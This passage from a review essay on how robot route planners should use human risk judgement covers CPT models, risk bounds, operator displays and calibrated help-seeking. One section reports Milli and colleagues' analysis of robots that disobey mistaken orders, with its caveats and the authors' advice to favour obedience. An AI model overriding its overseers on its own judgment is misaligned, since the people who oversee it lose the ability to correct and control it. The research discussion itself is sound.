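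The CPT program did better only with risk-sensitive users. With users who followed expected utility, the simpler program based on that theory did better. The CPT program also needs more comparisons because it has more settings to estimate. A designer who doesn't know which kind of user to expect could choose the program that does worse.

The simulated users also followed the kind of theory that the CPT program assumed, which made its task easier than it would be with people. The researchers measured how well each program chose movements for the user, not how accurately it recovered each value, so the result is only indirect evidence that the CPT program can separate values from distorted probabilities. They leave tests with people to future work. Those tests will also have to account for inconsistency, since the students in Tversky and Kahneman's study and the air traffic controllers often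 gave different answers to the same problem.

### Whether a planner should adopt human risk judgement

The main objection to these methods is that copying a biased judgement may make the robot slower or less safe. In the two-route example, a planner that copied a supervisor with median CPT settings would take the long route, which is six minutes worse in expectation. A planner that learned from an operator who treated the short route as harmless, having never seen a loss on it, would take that route and lose about ten robots in 1,000 drives instead of one, even if each robot was valuable enough to justify the long route.

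A planner that copies human judgement also removes a useful check, as does a supervisor who simply adopts the planner's estimate. Westin and colleagues concede that strategic conformance does not indicate how good a decision is and will sometimes reproduce human errors. The original MUFASA experiment couldn't measure this drawback, because every proposal solved the conflict.

The objection is strongest when the person has the facts wrong and weaker when they have different values, because designers have no special authority over what a robot is worth. A supervisor who refuses the short route may be exaggerating the risk, but may also know that the robot carries an irreplaceable instrument. In that case, a planner that ignored the refusal would repeat the designers' mistake of undervaluing the robot.

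#### When orders are mistaken

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analyse a similar problem mathematically. A person gives a robot a series of orders. Both want the same outcome, but only the person knows exactly what that is, and the person sometimes gives a bad order. An obedient robot always does what it is told. The alternative is a robot that uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, and then takes the action that best fits the estimate. The benefit of this independence is:

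autonomy advantage = expected reward of the robot's choice − expected reward of following the order

A robot that always obeys does only as well as the person's orders allow. Milli and colleagues prove that when the person makes mistakes and the robot's model of the person is correct, the best possible robot does better than an obedient one. Over time, it learns to follow orders only when they are right. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain, but it also takes longer to learn because the orders are less reliable evidence of what the person wants.

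These results favour treating a supervisor's correction as evidence about the goal, not just a command. But they depend on which features the robot's model includes. In simulations where the model left out features the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient one. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm, because it made the robot more obedient and still left it with an advantage.

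Suppose a planetary rover's planner accounts only for distance and obstacles, and its operators order a detour around sharp rocks to protect the wheels. On those measures, the detour is longer and no safer, so no set of preferences could make it the best choice. A rover that followed its own estimate would always ignore this order, even though the operators gave it because they knew about a hazard missing from the planner's features.

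Milli and colleagues propose a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, this helped robots with missing features and did not hurt the others. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience.

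The proof that independence is beneficial also assumes that people's mistakes are random. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many orders, but a consistent bias doesn't. Most drivers in the survey by Kwon and colleagues stopped at a light that would rarely have turned red, and a robot that assumed random errors would take this as evidence of what they wanted. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people's mistakes are not really random and call for better models of human behaviour.

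#### Adapting only among safe options

One reply to the objection is to let human judgement decide only between routes that are already safe enough. A chance constraint can rule out the others. In the two-route example, a bound of 2% allows both routes, so the planner can choose the long one if the supervisor prefers it. This adds six minutes on average, and designers could limit the added time too.

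The proposal to let controllers adjust the separation distance works similarly, as long as the software enforces the legal minimum. McPherson and colleagues' learned safe sets are another example, because they made robots turn earlier than necessary but never too late.

This seems the best response when the planner's risk estimates are good. It protects much less against hazards missing from the planner's model, because the planner will classify some dangerous routes as safe. If a supervisor avoids a route because of sharp rocks, that hazard needs to be added to the planner's map, because a setting for the supervisor's caution can't replace it.

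#### Predicting the person without changing the goal

Another approach is to keep the robot's goal and change only its prediction of the person. Kwon and colleagues' robot gave the risk of a collapsing tower the same weight as before, but it predicted that its partner would be cautious and so reached for a different cup. Kwon and colleagues stress that this differs from building a robot that always avoids risk.

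A route planner could do something similar by including the cost of likely interventions. The expected costs of the short and long routes are 20 and 26 minutes. Suppose the supervisor never interrupts the robot on the long route, and an interruption on the short one wastes 15 minutes without changing the risk. If s is the probability of an interruption, the planner should take the long route when:

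20 + 15 × s > 26

This is true when s is above 40%. The planner would still use its own estimate of the danger, and it would switch back if the supervisor became more relaxed about the short route.

This method creates its own danger because it rewards the planner for avoiding interventions. A supervisor who worries about boulders but overlooks soft sand will intervene less often on sand, so the planner will give sandy routes a lower penalty. The planner's objective therefore has to include the actual harm of getting stuck. Ideally, it would also penalize only needless interventions, but a robot often can't tell which ones were needless.

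#### Reducing conformance over time

Westin and colleagues suggest using conformance mainly to introduce a new system. The system would first propose solutions close to the user's own, then move towards better ones as the user came to trust it. They have not tested this approach, but it might prevent controllers from rejecting a good system before they have used it, and the gradual change could also teach them better solutions.

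Controllers may trust a machine because it agrees with them, even if it is unreliable. Westin warns that personalised systems can influence acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform, and regards this as an ethical problem. A controller who has accepted hundreds of familiar solutions may be badly prepared to judge the first unfamiliar one. Personalised advice can also complicate a change of shift, because the next controller has to understand solutions tailored to somebody else.

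## Showing supervisors the risk and letting them set its limit

A planner can report how much risk each route carries and let the supervisor set the acceptable limit, instead of inferring the supervisor's attitude to risk from past choices. The supervisor might relax the limit after seeing how much time it adds, or tighten it for a robot carrying an irreplaceable instrument.

### Goals and risk bounds instead of commands

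NASA JPL calls its version of this arrangement risk-aware human-cooperative autonomy. Operators give the robot high-level goals and bounds on risk instead of a detailed sequence of commands. The planner treats the bounds as chance constraints and looks for the best way to reach the goals within them. It keeps reporting its risk assessment, and the operators can change the goals or the bounds in response.

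Operators no longer have to plan each movement, but they have to choose a risk bound, which is harder than it looks. In the two-route example, a bound of 1% allows the short route, which takes 10 minutes, while a bound of 0.1% allows only the long route, which takes 25 minutes.

To choose between these bounds, an operator needs to know whether the percentage applies to a single drive or a whole mission. If it is the chance of losing the robot on a single drive, the chance of at least one loss over 100 drives is about 63% on the short route and 10% on the long one. If the 1% bound covers a whole mission of 100 drives, the planner can allow only about 0.01% per drive and will reject both routes.

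The operator also needs to know how much time the stricter bound adds. Over 100 drives, the long route takes 25 hours more and saves 0.9 robots on average. Someone who chooses 0.1% is therefore valuing a robot at about 28 hours or more, perhaps without realising it. The operator also doesn't see routes that narrowly miss the bound. With a 1% bound, the planner will discard a route with a risk of 1.1% even if it would save a whole day. It would help if the planner also reported the best route just outside the bound.

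Operators should also know which failures the bound covers, because a stricter bound gives no protection against hazards missing from the planner's map. They may also perceive a tenfold reduction in risk as smaller than it is. Under Tversky and Kahneman's probability-weighting formula, with their median estimates, people give 1% only about five times the weight of 0.1%, although the formula is unreliable for such small probabilities.

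JPL set out to study human factors as well as algorithms, but its description of the project reports no tests with operators. It therefore doesn't show whether people can choose such bounds well.

### Planning paths with automated help

Some evidence comes from experiments in which people used planning software to minimise costs other than risk. In *Human-Automated Path Planning Optimization and Decision Support*, Cummings, Marquez and Roy asked 34 people, mostly graduate students, to plan walks for an astronaut on the Moon. Participants placed waypoints on a map, and the software calculated the cost of the path. They could then adjust the path to make its cost as low as possible, under time pressure.

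Each participant worked with four definitions of cost, in the same order: distance, walking time, the astronaut's energy use, and energy use combined with the angle of the sun. Walking time depended on distance and slope. Some participants had a map with contour lines, some had one coloured by the lowest cost of reaching the goal from each point, and others had both.

Walking time was the hardest measure to minimise, although the researchers had expected the more complex measures to be harder. Participants' final paths took 26% longer than the fastest possible path. Their paths were only 3% worse than the best possible path on distance, and 6.5% worse on the combination of energy and sun angle. The type of map made no overall difference. Participants said they had generally looked for a short path whichever map they had.

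Cummings and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how much small changes to a path affected walking time. In one example, a small adjustment changed a path's time by 26%, while a larger adjustment to the same path changed its score on another measure by only 2.6%. They suggest that the large jumps on the display led people to make more adjustments without finding better paths.

This explanation is plausible, but the same sensitivity also inflates the measured errors. If a misplaced waypoint changes one cost ten times as much as another, an equally good planner will seem to do much worse on the first. Practice may also have helped with the more complex costs, which always came later. But people also took longest over walking time, which the size of the percentages can't explain.

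A planner's risk estimate could be just as sensitive. Moving the path of the robot beside the wall 10 cm further away removes more than three quarters of the calculated risk. An operator who watches this figure while editing a route might spend a long time trying to lower it, even though the changes depend mostly on the assumed error in the robot's position.

Adjusting a path is more likely to make it worse when the software's model is wrong. In two further trials, the researchers told participants that the calculated costs were inaccurate but still useful. When the cost was walking time, 6 of the 34 participants submitted a path worse than their first attempt, by 17% on average. When it was the combined cost, 12 did so, by 3% on average. This happened in only 2% of the trials with an accurate model.

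### Changing the planner's priorities during a mission

In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues gave operators more control over the planner. Thirty people each supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them, and destroyed hostile ones when the rules allowed. The planner proposed schedules, which the operators could accept, reject or modify.

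Ten operators had a planner with fixed priorities. Another ten could select one of five priorities at a time, and the remaining ten could select any combination. The priorities were covering ground, doing searches the operator requested, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Everyone completed two 20-minute missions, one with constant instructions and one with instructions that changed every five minutes.

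The groups did not differ significantly in the area they searched or the number of targets they found, tracked or destroyed. But operators who could combine priorities were more confident and rated their own performance higher. They also used incoming intelligence to classify unknown targets more accurately than those with fixed priorities (p = 0.003), which suggests that they followed the mission more closely.

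Operators who could select only one priority found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when their instructions were to search. However, they changed the settings 28 times per mission on average, compared with 12 for those who could combine priorities. Three of the ten also destroyed a target when the rules forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. The numbers are small, but they give some reason to let operators set a risk bound alongside their other priorities instead of making them switch between a "safe" mode and a "fast" one.

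None of the five priorities was risk, but Clare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that did include it. In that experiment, by Forest and colleagues, six people planned missions for several drones. Some interfaces let them change the weights the planner gave to risk, target value, mission time and two other factors. They were told to achieve a high target value in a short time, and by those measures the best plans came from an interface that did not let them change the weights.

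The operators may not have chosen badly. They said afterwards that they had applied their own tolerance for risk, so they may have given up some value for safer plans. Cautious operators will look less competent than they are if an experiment scores only speed and target value. Participants also gave their highest ratings to the interface that let them control the most, but six people are too few to show whether that control was useful.

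### Displays of routes and risks

Operators need to know where a route goes before they can negotiate over it. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2* (Perelman, Wright and colleagues, 2020) describes two displays that the US Army developed for crews supervising robotic vehicles. The existing interface drew only a connection between the start and the destination. The new Transparent Route Planner shows the whole route, including how the vehicle will get around buildings.

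Ten civilian staff of the Army's research laboratory tested the new display by drawing the route they expected the vehicle to take. The area between the drawn route and the actual one was 83% smaller on average than with the old interface. But the new display showed them the actual route, so they only had to copy it, and the researchers attribute the remaining error to the drawing task. The test confirms that the old interface left out essential information, but it doesn't show that people could judge whether the route was safe.

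The other display, the Comparator Display, scores routes on criteria such as ease of travel, radio signal and avoidance of possible roadside bombs. In its test, the same ten people saw one route at a time and guessed which criteria the planner had used. They completed 44 trials without the display and then the same 44 with it. Nine of the ten improved, and the average gain was about 16%, short of the project's 25% target. Practice could explain some of this gain. The participants also didn't choose between routes, which is what the display is for.

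Participants found the display's scale hard to understand, so the researchers changed it. In the new version, a route with cost x on some criterion gets the score:

score = 2 − x / m + |2 − M / m|

Here m is the lowest route cost and M is the highest. If the criterion were the risk of losing the robot, the short route in the two-route example would score 0 and the long one 9. But routes with risks of one in 100,000 and one in a million would also score 0 and 9, because the formula depends only on ratios. A supervisor who relied on these scores might order a long detour to avoid a negligible danger.

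#### Frequencies and maps

Stating risks as frequencies would make their actual size clear. For example, the display could show that the short route would lose about 10 robots in 1,000 drives, while the long one would lose about 1 and take 250 hours more. Supervisors would then know what the percentage refers to and could compare the frequencies with the fleet's record. This format seems likely to help, but neither Cummings and colleagues nor Perelman and colleagues displayed probabilities of failure, so their experiments can't confirm it.

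A tally would also be better than letting supervisors watch simulated drives, since about 37% of supervisors who watched 1,000 drives on the long route would see no losses.

*Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on remotely operated ground robots, compares several kinds of map that can show operators where the danger lies. A map that marks ground only as passable or impassable needs little bandwidth and is easy to overlay on video, but it doesn't show how risky the passable ground is. A map with a continuous scale shows degrees of risk but can overwhelm the operator. More recent maps also show the type of terrain and the uncertainty in the robot's assessment of it.

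A risk map should show uncertainty with its own symbol or colour. ProTrav, the planner that adds 1.645 standard deviations to its mean cost, gives the same score of 1 to a slope with a known cost of 1 and to poorly scanned ground with a mean cost of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.3. A supervisor may want to avoid the slope but send the robot to scan the other patch more closely. If the map shows only the combined score, the supervisor can't tell which is which.

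#### Reasons for a route

A short explanation can identify the hazard behind a risk estimate. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this with an autonomous vessel in a harbour. After an alert, a vision-language model examines the camera image, selects one of several short paths over open water, and explains its choice in a few phrases. In one run, it identified a diver's flag on a buoy to the right and advised passing slowly to the left because there might be people in the water. An operator who had missed the flag would learn much more from that explanation than from a collision probability.

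Operators thought aloud during five live runs, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards. The operators preferred short phrases to dense text. They wanted hazards and the vessel's path marked on the camera picture because they found it hard to watch a separate map as well. They also needed a constant indication of whether they or the software had control.

A system can explain a scene sensibly and still choose a bad path. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, the best model scored 0.87 out of 1 for understanding the situation. The best system for choosing a path picked one that human judges accepted in 68% of scenes, compared with 45% for always stopping. Newer models may have narrowed the gap between understanding a scene and choosing a path, but an operator would still have to check that the path matched the explanation.

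### Better decisions or only more confidence

Confidence and performance can change independently. In the study by Clare and colleagues, operators gained confidence but did not achieve significantly more. In the grid experiment by Conlon and colleagues, the robot's self-ratings reduced failures without significantly raising trust.

Some displays do seem to improve decisions. Perelman and colleagues cite experiments on a military defence task in which an automated system recommended plans. The team performed better when the system also displayed the weight given to each factor, each plan's projected success, and whether that projection relied on uncertain information.

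Automated help can also make people less attentive. Cummings and colleagues cite an earlier study, also on planning for space exploration, in which automated path planning reduced errors and saved time but left participants less aware of the situation.

A good test of a risk display would include both safe routes and dangerous routes that the planner wrongly rates as safe. Suppose supervisors accept 70% of the safe routes and 40% of the dangerous ones without the display. If they accept 90% and 60% with it, the display has mainly made them more willing to agree with the planner. If they accept 90% and 20%, it has helped them tell the routes apart. The Army's tests did not make this comparison, because participants never had to accept or reject a route.

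### Robots that ask for help

Watching a display all day is tiring, and most users in the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues wanted the robot to ask when it needed help. The robot has to ask often enough to avoid preventable mistakes, but not so often that it saves its supervisor little work.

*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham et al., 2024) proposes Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning, a method for setting this balance. In one of the paper's tasks, a robot arm helps a person sort objects into bins without knowing the person's sorting rule. A carrot, for example, could belong with the vegetables or with the orange things.

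The robot gives each possible intention a confidence score and works out the best action for it. It then adds up the scores of intentions that lead to the same action and keeps the actions whose total reaches a threshold. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks the person. Suppose that for the carrot, the vegetable bin scores 0.5, the orange bin 0.4 and the toy bin 0.1. The robot asks if the threshold is 0.3 but puts the carrot in the vegetable bin if the threshold is 0.45.

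To set the threshold, the researchers tested many candidates on 500 example interactions. They kept a candidate only if there was strong evidence that the robot would miss the right action no more often than the user allowed. Their guarantee holds with 99% probability if new situations come from the same range as the examples. The user can also limit how often the robot asks, but sometimes no threshold satisfies both limits.

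| Task | Success without help | Success with help | Runs in which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation around a simulated home | 73% | 86% | 34% |
| Sorting with a real robot arm | 62% | 85% | 95% |

An earlier calibrated method reached the same success rates but asked for help in 48% and 96% of runs. The new method needed much less help in navigation but only slightly less in sorting. The robot had to ask for help with roughly two thirds of the objects to get 85% of sorting runs right.

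This method deals with uncertainty about what the person wants, not about how dangerous a route is. But a route planner could still use its rule of asking only when the answer would affect the robot's action. For example, if a planner has a risk bound of 1% and estimates the risk of the fastest route at between 0.5% and 0.9%, it doesn't need to ask, because the route is acceptable either way. If the range is 0.8% to 1.2%, asking is worthwhile.

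The supervisor may also not know the answer, which is a harder problem. Lidard and colleagues assume that people answer correctly, and people usually do know how they want their vegetables sorted. But an operator who has to judge whether a patch of sand will support a rover may know no more than the planner. A calibrated threshold can limit how many questions the planner asks, but it can't make the operator's answers reliable.

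Asking the supervisor also works only if the robot has time to wait for an answer. Christensen and colleagues cite research suggesting that operators may need more than 20 seconds to take control of an automated inland vessel, even in simple situations. Their system therefore starts a cautious manoeuvre after alerting the operator, who can override it at any time.

### Modelling each operator's tolerance for risk

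If supervisors differ in how much risk they accept, a planner with one fixed limit will seem too risky to some and too cautious to others. Feng and colleagues argue that remotely operated robots need a model of each operator's risk tolerance. They use "tele-traversability" to mean a joint assessment of whether the robot can cross a piece of ground and whether the operator finds the crossing acceptable. They also identify a gap between "mathematically defined risk" and "operator-perceived risk", similar to the risk interpretation gap.

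They base their case partly on driving research, which has found lasting differences in how people follow other cars, brake and take risks. A remote operator also has a delayed and incomplete view of the ground, so differences in experience and trust are likely to matter more.

Feng and colleagues propose several measures of agreement. One compares the point at which the operator begins to refuse a route, τₕ, with the robot's own limit, τᵣ:

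threshold alignment = 1 − |τₕ − τᵣ| / Δτ, or zero if this is negative

Δτ is the range used to scale the difference. The alignment is 0.75 if an operator refuses routes above 0.5%, the planner's limit is 1%, and Δτ is 2%. Another measure is the proportion of the robot's terrain assessments that the operator interprets correctly. A low score would suggest that the operator and the planner disagree because the display is unclear, in which case changing the planner's risk limit would be the wrong remedy.

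A planner could reach high agreement with an operator by copying the operator's mistakes, so high agreement is not necessarily good. Feng and colleagues warn that too much agreement may indicate poor collaboration, and they propose measuring task performance as well. Their survey suggests these measures for future research but doesn't test them.

An operator's limit may also change during a shift. Feng and colleagues suggest that people under a heavy workload rely more on whatever is most noticeable, which can make them inconsistent rather than simply more cautious. A planner that treated every refusal by a tired operator as a lasting preference would learn the wrong limit.

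### Finding out how much risk someone accepts

Paté-Cornell (2025) argues in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples* that there is no correct attitude to risk that designers could build into every planner. People can check whether information is right, but decision-makers can reasonably differ in how they feel about the same uncertain outcomes. A system that advises someone should therefore use that person's attitude, which somebody must first find out.

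Paté-Cornell illustrates this with a patient whose biopsy was negative but whose scan was slightly unclear. An AI system recommended a surgical test. The patient declined and was still free of cancer 25 years later, though that outcome doesn't show that her decision was right. Her decision may have reflected different information as well as a different attitude to risk, because she also had a second medical opinion and knew more about her family history.

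#### Measuring the attitude

In the expected-utility theory that Paté-Cornell uses, a function U gives the value of each outcome x to the decision-maker. Aversion to risk at x is:

a = −U″(x) / U′(x)

If a is the same for every outcome, an uncertain cost Z is as bad as a certain cost of:

(1/a) × ln E[exp(aZ)]

Suppose one supervisor has an *a* of 0.0005 per minute. To this person, the short route seems as bad as a guaranteed 22.9 minutes and the long route as bad as 26.3, so the short route is preferable. For a supervisor with an *a* of 0.001, the figures are 27.0 and 26.7, so the long route is slightly better.

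These two supervisors would be hard to tell apart with small gambles. Offered a coin toss between no delay and a 100-minute delay, the first would treat it like a certain delay of 50.6 minutes and the second like one of 51.2. Even if the coin toss were over losing the robot, which counts as a 1,000-minute delay, their answers would be 562 and 620 minutes. Since people's answers to such gambles can change within days, it would probably be better to ask supervisors more than once, and about routes like those they will supervise.

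In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) also conclude that some ways of measuring risk attitudes are much more reliable than others. They warn that hypothetical choices do not predict actual ones. This is a problem for planners, because researchers can't ask operators to risk a real rover just to measure their risk attitudes.

#### Whose attitude should count

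The person operating a system may not be the right person to set its risk limit. A Mars rover's operators don't own it, and its limit shouldn't change with each shift. Paté-Cornell acknowledges that a system's designers may not know who will use it, or may have to serve a group whose members disagree. In such cases, the organisation probably has to set the limit, even if some operators find it too strict or too loose.

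Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish AI agents designed as proxies, which copy their user's attitude to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose attitude to risk is set or tightly constrained by their developers. The proxy model suits a surveyor who owns a drone and flies it over empty land. It is harder to justify for a delivery robot among pedestrians, since they bear part of the risk and never agreed to its owner's tolerance for it.

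There is also an old argument that people who always maximise expected value do better over many decisions. It is somewhat persuasive for a company with thousands of cheap robots, whose losses largely average out. It is much weaker for a single rover, because one loss ends the mission.

Paté-Cornell imagines a knob in a driverless car that would let passengers set their own aversion to risk, but notes possible liability issues if the car crashed with the knob set to a high tolerance. Clatterbuck and colleagues raise a similar concern about developers, who may be legally and morally responsible for agents that behave recklessly. Developers could reduce this problem by limiting the risk an operator can choose. For example, an operator might be free to set any risk bound up to 1% but need someone else's approval to go higher.
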